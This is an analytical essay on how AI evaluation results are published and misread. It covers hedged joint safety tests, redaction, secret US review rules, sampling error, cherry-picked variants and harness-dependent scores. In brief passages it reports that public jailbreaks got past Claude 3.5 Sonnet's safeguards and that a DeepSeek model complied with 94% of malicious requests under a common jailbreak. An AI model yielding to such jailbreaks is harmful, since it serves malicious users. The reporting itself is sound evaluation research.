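In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the speedup. According to gw, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the research accumulated over that time to a single model in about March 2026. Some larger training runs may have followed in quick succession. If the speedup came from this backlog of research, the pace could slow again. The commenter calls METR's main chart "clickbaity" and thinks METR should have discussed this possibility. Pachocki gives a similar explanation in a footnote, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and a smaller part to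 automation, though he adds that AI helped design the most recent models.

Others doubt the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. This seems unlikely to thezvi, who nevertheless points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a line of code is 3.6. If the old method divides the line into four tokens and the new one divides it into three, the average loss per token rises from 0.9 to 1.2, although the model predicts the line just as well. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, the chart may hide some of the progress made before 2026.

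This would make the earlier line too flat and the ratio between the two slopes too large. If loss had been falling by 0.04 a year, for instance, the speedup would be about fourfold instead of sevenfold. But a change OpenAI made in 2024 can't explain a fall in 2026. The recent improvement looks real, though the figure of 7.1 is uncertain and the cause of the speedup is unclear.

The release prompted other companies to respond, as one would expect from Cotra's argument. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported 0.819, close to the figure for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI, so OpenAI's internal measurement had become a small shared test. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).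 Thezvi had suspected that securities law would keep the company quiet until 14 December because it had recently sold shares to the public. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks that any system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

### Whether anyone can act on a hedged result

A result can be so heavily qualified that it is useless. In the second joint exercise, the two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili. Kenya took part in the exercise, and a Kenyan ministry choosing between the models would want to know which was safer, but the published report doesn't identify the safer one. OpenAI's proposal has a similar weakness. Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes, so a company could endorse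 the proposal without changing its plans.

Defenders of early release can reply that the joint exercises were written for other testers, who got results they could use without knowing the models' names. In the third exercise, doubling each agent's allowance of text from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, so a tester with similar models and tasks can avoid paying for the larger allowance. Models E and F also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so anyone planning a similar test now knows to look for such faults before blaming the model.

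They can also say that naming the models would have turned a single run of 156 tasks into a league table. This fear is reasonable, given how the press treated the first AILuminate grades. It justifies leaving out a ranking when the scores are close, but not when they differ by 31 points, as they did in one language. The network could have named the models there and still warned that it had run the test only once.

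Anonymity did little to protect the companies in the second exercise. Anyone can download both models, and the prompts are public in Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit. A determined rival could work out which model was which, but the ministry probably wouldn't have the staff to try.

The strongest argument for publishing early is that other people can improve a rough result once they have seen it, provided they have enough detail to work with. Microsoft could add a comparable figure because it had OpenAI's test data, but nobody outside the network has enough detail to settle the contradiction over Models E and F.

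## The case for telling overseers everything and the public less

People can misuse the same details that let outsiders check a result. If an evaluator publishes the prompts that made a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus, anyone can copy them before the developer fixes the fault. A full account of how one company trains its models could help rivals build stronger ones sooner. People who take the third view therefore want evaluators to show all their evidence to overseers and give the public a shorter version.

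Supporters of this approach see publication as only one way to get a danger fixed. A government that learns privately that a model can break into power stations can warn the power companies or press the developer to delay the release, whether or not the public knows. Anthropic's draft federal bill includes a version of this idea, requiring evaluators to report imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

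### McCandlish's defense of redaction

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended this approach on X on 5 November 2026, after the company had cut much of the evidence from METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post in full. McCandlish argues against revealing exactly what drives the speedup because the information is commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR is worried about.

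McCandlish admits that Anthropic "redacted a lot" and that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He calls this a tradeoff and thinks Anthropic made the right choice, though the company is still weighing the pros and cons.

Cotra's argument for openness doesn't fully answer McCandlish's worry about methods that make models more capable. Cotra wants companies to learn from each other's safety work, such as ways of monitoring AI agents. An evaluator could partly satisfy both by publishing how a company monitors its agents and leaving out how it trains them.

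A harder problem for McCandlish is that his two reasons, safety and commercial secrecy, justify the same cuts. A company would want to hide a profitable training method even if publishing it were harmless, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have cut for safety alone.

METR also lacks the power that an overseer would need under this view. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, but METR can't order a company to fix or delay anything. Governments sometimes can, so the view depends heavily on how well they handle what they learn.

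### Two joint tests in 2024

In November 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test of a model. The model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had gone on sale four weeks earlier. The institutes tested its skills in biology, hacking and software development, and the American institute also tested its safeguards. It reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most cases, which reflected badly on a named American product.

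A month later the institutes published a second report, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They compared o1 with four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
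| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The two hacking results point in opposite directions. o1's lead in the American test was four challenges out of 40, which could easily be luck, and the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. A government that relied on only one tester could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI received the findings before it released o1 on 5 December, and the public got them on 18 December. The American testers had help from the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which a private evaluator could not easily have arranged.

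The UK institute said it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time". The American institute reported that o1 did about as well as the best earlier models on multiple-choice questions about biology research, and better when it could use specialist software. Readers therefore knew that the UK institute had withheld findings, and they had the American result on the same subject. They could not tell whether the UK institute had found something alarming or only wanted to protect its test questions.

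The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. This limits the safety test, because the released product could have been more dangerous than the version they tested.

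### How much the American center publishes

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and NIST had published reports on about five of them. That share, about one in eight, is approximate because a single report can cover several models. The reports covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, several DeepSeek models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST has since added reports on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

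Apart from the international network's trial run on Llama, only the two reports from 2024 assess new American models. The five since then all assess Chinese models, and some are harsh. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for NIST's American reference models.

Part of this pattern has a fair explanation, though it can't explain why the center published on American models in 2024 and then stopped. Anyone can download the DeepSeek models and try the same jailbreak, so attackers learned little from the report that they couldn't find out themselves. American developers hand over unreleased models in confidence and might stop if the center published every weakness.

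NIST reports that the center chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look worst. The center has made no similar public commitment about which evaluations it will publish. Even readers who trust its choice of tests may therefore not know why it published a report on DeepSeek rather than on an American rival.

In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials restricted publication further by telling the center to stop issuing model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing continued internally. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

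The U.S. center has stopped publishing assessments of American models, but it still publishes other research. On 23 July it published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with its British counterpart. In November it released draft guidance on measuring how much AI increases what a person can do, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes the center as having stopped publishing its research.

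The Kimi K3 report also shows how much an institute can safely publish about hacking. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. A security officer can use these numbers to judge how worried to be, but nobody could learn from them how to carry out an attack. The risk of helping attackers is therefore a good reason to withhold the working exploits, but a much weaker reason to withhold the scores.

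The UK institute has continued to publish results for named American models. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a 71.4% success rate on the institute's hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos. Developers also publish some of the institute's findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or the companies may not have been free to mention what it found.

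### The undisclosed American framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House framework that sets the rules for these reviews is still unpublished. CBS News reports that neither officials nor the companies have to publish the results or even say who took part.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its article *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products and which customers can use them, with no outside oversight. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen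 organizations from the left and right also asked for the text.

The government released 132 pages in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost everything of substance was blank and that the pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret rules invite corruption, as well as mistakes that openness could prevent.

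On 30 October the government refused to release any of a further 30 records, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the records as the framework itself, which is only seven pages long, a draft executive order, and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model early. The government's grounds for withholding them include national security, business confidentiality and the privacy of presidential advice. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

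The case for hiding the lists of partners is clearer than the case for hiding the framework. The lists come from companies' confidential customer lists, and a hostile state could use them to decide whom to hack. For the framework, the White House has argued that some of the testing involves classified information, but TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* also quotes a spokesperson who said officials would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. The spokesperson was claiming discretion over what to release, which has nothing to do with preventing harm.

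De Mooy (2026) proposes a compromise in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepting that it is reasonable to review powerful models before release. Export rules have long stated publicly how strong encryption or how fast a computer must be before a seller needs permission, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants the same for AI, with public thresholds, deadlines and outcomes but secret tests.

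Developers could try to keep a model just below a published threshold. Withholding the framework from the public does little to stop those who take part in the reviews, because they presumably know much of it already.

### The request to let American testers go first

Supporters of private disclosure must also decide which overseers to trust. In September 2026 Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

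The UK institute did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of American organizations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

The official's reason fits the third view well. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, each additional copy increases the chance of a leak before anyone has fixed those flaws. But if American reviewers used all 30 days of early access, British reviewers would have no time to test before the launch. The public would also lose the tester that publishes more, and both governments would lose a second opinion like the one that complicated the hacking results for o1.

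The administration has since dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report and published in The Straits Times on 12 October 2026. Britain's access had depended on an informal request that American officials could make and withdraw within weeks.

### Reassuring and worrying silences

The main objection to private disclosure is that when nothing is published, the public can't tell whether to be reassured or worried. Suppose the American center tests a new model and publishes nothing. It may have found no new danger, or it may have found a serious one that the developer is fixing or has decided to ignore. A hospital deciding whether to let the model into its computer systems doesn't know which of these is true.

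The center hasn't said what rule it follows for publishing results on American models, so its silence about one of them is hard to interpret. If it never publishes such results, its silence carries no information. If it usually published good results, silence would suggest a bad one, and developers with good results would press it to publish.

Supporters can answer that the hospital doesn't need to know, because the government will step in if the danger is serious. The American government did so in 2026. De Mooy describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models under an export-control order and a restricted two-week rollout of GPT-5.6. But Transformer reports that CAISI played only a minor part in these decisions, and that its tests seem to have had little influence on the order against Anthropic. Officials who have secret evidence may act on it or for other reasons.

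There is also little public evidence that developers act on outside findings. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines 449 published evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings that its researchers classed as significant risks, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They counted only fixes that a company had documented and linked to the finding, so they could have missed many others. The result shows that outsiders can seldom confirm that a company acted on a warning, but it doesn't prove that companies ignore warnings.

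Supporters have proposed or tried several ways to help the public interpret the absence of published results. An overseer can publish a summary that gives its verdict but omits the dangerous details, as the institutes did for o1. But as with the joint exercises, a summary is of little use to a buyer if it hides which model did badly. CAICT, a Chinese research institute with ties to the state, has found serious risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of its reported results are anonymous.

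A named reviewer can also read the full evidence and say publicly whether the short version is fair. METR read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and published its conclusion that the public version understated how fast progress was accelerating. A reviewer who can publish such criticism is much more useful than one who can only approve the report. But developers still control access and can replace a reviewer they find too critical.

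The remaining option is to publish later, as the UK institute, AISI, did in July 2026 when it included results from internal tests it had run in 2025 in an analysis of open models. Many secrets about hacking stop being dangerous once software companies have fixed the flaws. Later release works less well for biology, because the human body's weaknesses can't be fixed like software flaws, and it doesn't help people choosing a model today. Whoever delays publication should also set a date, or at least name an event that will trigger it. AISI did neither when it held back its biology findings on o1.

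## How far early numbers can be wrong

Delaying a result is easier to justify if the early figure is likely to be off by 30 points than by two. Some figures change within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's 3 September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. In the earliest copy, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a rival model, scored 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Three hours later its score was 78%, and by the next day it was 83%. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run.

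The mathematics scores are easier to understand as numbers of problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, reports in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that the hardest tier has 43 problems, two of them public. Every score in the archived copies is a whole number of problems out of the other 41: 36 for 87.8%, 34 for 83% and 32 for 78%, so the ten-point drop came from four problems.

### Small samples

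Suppose a model has a probability p of solving each task, and the tester records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A success lies 1 − p above the true rate and a failure lies p below it. The average squared distance, or variance, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true rate:

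√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. At a pass rate of 40%, that margin is about 14 percentage points either way on 50 tasks and 3 on 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

Readers also need to know whether a "±" means one standard error or a 95% margin. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 38% ± 3 on 290 problems and 19% ± 6 on 48 harder ones. These ± values match the formula for one standard error, so the true rate will lie outside such a range about a third of the time. The 95% margins are about 6 and 11 points.

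If the errors in two models' scores are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. For two scores near 40% on 156 tasks each, the standard error of the difference is then √(2 × 0.24/156), or 5.5 points. This is why only gaps of about 11 points, or two standard errors, counted in the third international joint exercise. A tester who gives both models identical tasks can often detect smaller gaps, because a hard task tends to lower both scores and part of the error cancels.

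The formula works only if the tasks are independent. If a set of 50 tasks consists of ten puzzles in five near-identical versions, a model that solves one version will probably solve the other four. The set then gives little more information than ten tasks would, and the margin grows from 14 points to about 30.

The usual margin-of-error formula also doesn't work when a model never fails. It gives a margin of zero, which makes a clean early record on a short safety test look more reassuring than it should. A chatbot that breaks the rules at a rate of q gets through n prompts without a violation with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n. A chatbot with a perfect record on 1,200 prompts, the size of AILuminate's demo, could therefore break the rules 0.25% of the time, well above the 0.1% limit for the top grade. It would need about 3,000 clean answers to rule out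 a rate above that limit.

### Repeated looks

Testers can usually watch the scores come in. Suppose two models are equally good, and the tester compares them after every 200 tasks up to 1,000, ready to announce a winner as soon as the gap passes the usual 5% threshold. Each look has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm across all five is about 14%, almost three times what the tester intended. It would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, if the looks were independent, but they overlap because each one includes all the tasks from the looks before it. The correlation between the test statistics at an earlier look j and a later look k is √(j/k), which is 0.71 for the first two.

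A stricter threshold at each look repairs the damage. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock worked out a constant one: with five looks, testing at about 1.6% each time keeps the overall rate at 5%. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts out very strict and relaxes as the data accumulate. For two models that score near 40%, the lead needed to declare a winner, in percentage points, is:

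| Tasks per model | Usual 5% rule | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6 | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| 400 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| 600 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 800 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

O'Brien and Fleming's rule suits an evaluator who wants to be able to raise an alarm early. It allows an announcement after 200 tasks only if the gap is enormous, and it raises the lead required at the end only slightly, from 4.3 points to 4.5. But the evaluator has to fix the schedule in advance and stick to it.

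Early winners also tend to look better than they are. If one model's true lead is 4 points, a tester who follows the usual rule can announce it after 200 tasks only if chance has raised the measured lead to at least 9.6 points. Any announcement at that stage that names the better model therefore reports more than twice its true lead.

### Order of completion

Models finish easy tasks sooner than hard ones, so early scores can be too high. Suppose the 200 easiest tasks in a test of 1,000 come back first, and the model passes 80% of them and 40% of the other 800. The first report gives a score of 80%, but the final score is (160 + 320)/1,000, or 48%. A confidence interval doesn't account for this error. The interval for the first 200 tasks runs from 74% to 86%, and more easy tasks would only narrow it around 80%.

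The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, a model has to work out a rule from a few examples of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that when the foundation ran OpenAI's o3 at its highest reasoning setting on 100 hidden puzzles, the model returned only 37 answers, 82% of which were right. The earlier answers were more accurate than the later ones, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that o3 also failed at lower settings. Depending on how o3 would have done on the 63 unanswered puzzles, its full score could have been anything from 30% to 93%.

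The foundation kept the 82% off its leaderboard and wrote that nobody should report it, but published it in the article "in the spirit of transparency". That is an odd compromise, since a journalist can copy a number from an article as easily as from a leaderboard. The surrounding explanation was good, though, and would have been hard to give without the number.

Testers can avoid most of this error by shuffling the tasks into random batches and waiting for every task in a batch to finish before they publish. In the imaginary test, a complete random batch of 200 would have scored about 48%, give or take 7 points. Shuffling without waiting doesn't help, because the easy tasks in each batch still finish first.

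Another remedy is to count unfinished tasks as failures, which can make a model look worse than it is. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems. Epoch wanted results quickly, so it sent those problems straight to scoring, which usually meant a fail. Grok 4's official score was 2%, or one problem. If it had also solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%.

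Excluding the awkward tasks instead makes two models' scores hard to compare. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model stepped in. Suppose Fable averaged 50% on the 113. Full marks on the other nine would raise its average to 53.7%, still behind Astra. Adding the nine tasks could eliminate Astra's lead only if Fable scored below about 25% on the 113.

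### Missing participants

The same arithmetic applies when some companies don't report their results. Suppose six developers take part in a shared safety test, but only four report results, and three of those pass. The published pass rate is 3/4, or 75%. The pass rate across all six is between 3/6, if both developers that didn't report failed, and 5/6, if both passed. In general, with N participants, k reported passes and m participants that didn't report, the overall pass rate lies between k/N and (k + m)/N.

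The gap between the lower and upper limits is m/N, where m is the number of companies that have not reported and N is the total. Here that is 2/6, or 33 percentage points. The gap would shrink only if one of the two missing companies reported, however long the tests of the other four ran.

A reader who thinks that companies keep quiet about bad results should expect a figure nearer the bottom of the range. If silent developers pass half as often as the others, at 37.5%, the expected share is (3 + 0.75)/6, or about 63%. Readers can only calculate this if they know there were six participants, and a right of silent exit can hide that number.

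### Selecting the best result

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model and publishes the best score. Each variant's score is its true level plus some luck. Half the time, the best score will be at least 1.50 standard errors above the true level, and on average it will be 1.54 above. The chance that all ten fall below a given score is the chance for one variant raised to the tenth power. For that to be 50%, the chance for one must be 0.5^(1/10), or 93.3%, which corresponds to 1.50 standard errors.

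| Number of equal variants | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | about 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If ten variants each have a true pass rate of 40% on a test of 100 tasks, the standard error of each score is 4.9 points, and the best of the ten scores about 47.5% on average. If the developer runs that variant again on fresh tasks, it should score about 40%.

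Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the variants' true levels have a standard deviation of 5 points and the test's chance error is also 5 points, then on average half of the winner's lead over the others will remain on a retest. This share is the variance of the true levels divided by the total variance, here 25/(25 + 25). It is much smaller when developers try many near-identical variants on a short test.

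A company can also select among runs or settings. OpenAI stated in a disclaimer to its GPT-6 Astra announcement that the scores were the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. Forlini found that a draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest ARC test, while the published version gave 99.99%. Such a difference could come from the choice of effort level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with software suited to OpenAI's models, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at six levels of effort. It scored 98.6% at the highest level and 99.9% at a lower one.

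That selection added about a point, which hardly matters. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that doing so helps their marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's technical document omitted the number of questions in its hallucination test. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the move from 4.2% to 2% and back was larger than chance would produce.

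### o3 on ARC-AGI

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented a preview of o3 with the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation had tested the preview on 100 hidden puzzles and published the scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It tested the public release four months later.

| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
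| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |

The drop is too large to be due to chance. Even the smallest gap between the two versions, from 75.7% to 53%, is 22.7 points, more than three times the standard error of a difference between two scores like these, which is about 6.6 points. Seven of the 100 puzzles got no answer at the medium setting and counted as failures, but dropping them would have raised the score only to 57%.

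The two preview scores came from the same model, so the difference between them is due to changed elicitation. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 added 11.8 points and took 172 times as much computing. At ARC Prize's current prices, the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560. OpenAI also said that the released product offered less computing than the preview had used.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was also a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and products and able to take in images. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles but had not directly trained the released model on them. Because the model and the computing budget changed together, nobody can say how many of the 22.7 points came from each. To separate the two effects, ARC Prize would have had to run the preview on the new budget or the released model on the old one.

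The December scores were accurate for the preview of o3, and the article gave the number of samples, the cost and the training on ARC puzzles, but the scores were a poor guide to what customers would get. ARC Prize was also too optimistic about o3's performance on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where it thought the model might score under 30%. The released model scored under 3%.

### Elicitation without a change of model

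Later tests on ARC-AGI-3 show how much elicitation alone can change a score. The benchmark consists of simple games without instructions, and a model scores well if it works out the rules and wins in few moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly under the official harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

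OpenAI stood to gain from the higher score, but ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted its argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to harnesses built for the benchmark, but not to general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

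In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features, where it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". The 37-point gap between the best scores is larger than the gap between the o3 preview and the released model at the medium setting, so changes to the model may not have been the main cause of o3's drop.

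Comparing scores from different harnesses can be badly misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness on the hidden games. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%. Its improvement over Sol was very large either way, but the mismatch overstated it by about two-thirds, at 92 points instead of 55.

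### o3 on FrontierMath

On the day it presented the preview, OpenAI also announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, according to *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* (The Decoder). Epoch had not run the test, and its lead mathematician said Epoch could not yet vouch for the figure. When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). OpenAI's December results had included a lower score close to Epoch's, but the higher one became the headline figure.

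OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. The 95% intervals, roughly 19% to 32% for OpenAI and 7% to 13% for Epoch, don't overlap, so luck on individual problems is not enough to explain the gap. Epoch suggests three explanations: better software around the model, more computing or a different set of problems. The first two are differences in elicitation, and the third would matter if the 180 earlier problems were easier. The released model also differed from the preview, as the ARC results had shown. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

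Some people suspected another cause, that OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep private. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders could not rule it out in December, when they had only OpenAI's word for the score.

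The test itself also had faults, which took much longer to emerge. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after people had checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, so the provisional estimate had been too low. Epoch was still right to publish it, because anyone about to quote a FrontierMath score learned a month sooner that the score was unreliable.

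Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. When an answer key is wrong, every model that finds the correct solution is marked as failing. The old percentages were therefore too low for reasons unrelated to sample size, though comparisons between models were more reliable. Neither of o3's scores, 25% and 10%, was a sound measure of how much of this mathematics it could do.

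### Llama 4 on Arena

Arena, called Chatbot Arena in early 2025, ranks models by popular vote. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an AI model d points ahead of its opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

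In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, which ranked second. The score was for an "experimental chat version". The version that developers could download ranked 32nd when Arena added it. Forlini recalls that Meta denied artificially boosting its results, but that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental version to appeal to voters.

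Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena leading up to the release. Arena let a small group of favored companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and submit only their preferred model's score. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own private variants and found gains even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

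Chance alone would produce a gain much smaller than 100 points unless each variant had very few votes. Between evenly matched models, one point on Arena's scale changes the probability of winning by about 0.14 percentage points. After 3,000 votes, the standard error of a win rate is about 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 points on the scale. The best of ten identical variants would then score about 10 points too high, and the best of 27 about 13. To gain 100 points with that many votes, a developer would need variants that voters like to different degrees.

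Arena similarly objected that the simulation treated real differences in quality as an unfair advantage. It also said that it published a score only for a model the developer had released. New votes after the release also remove most of the effect of luck. Arena's reply is reasonable on luck but weaker on the advantage of practice, since a company that has tried 27 variants has had 27 chances to learn what Arena's voters like, and smaller developers had fewer.

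Llama 4 fell mainly because the version that did well was not the one people could download. Arena's policy of scoring released models had failed to prevent this. A chance difference of thirteen points might move a model a few places near the top of the table, but probably not thirty places. Elicitation had little to do with the fall, because the same kind of visitors judged both versions by the same voting method.

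### Rules and scores in late 2026

The testing bodies now have rules against several of these errors. Under its current policy, ARC Prize publishes results for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after the model's release, and sponsors can't impose a longer embargo. If it leaves out a reasoning level, it explains why. It reports scores from the two harnesses separately and labels each one. ARC Prize counts unfinished tasks as wrong on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, where it notes that "preview" results are unofficial and may be based on incomplete testing.

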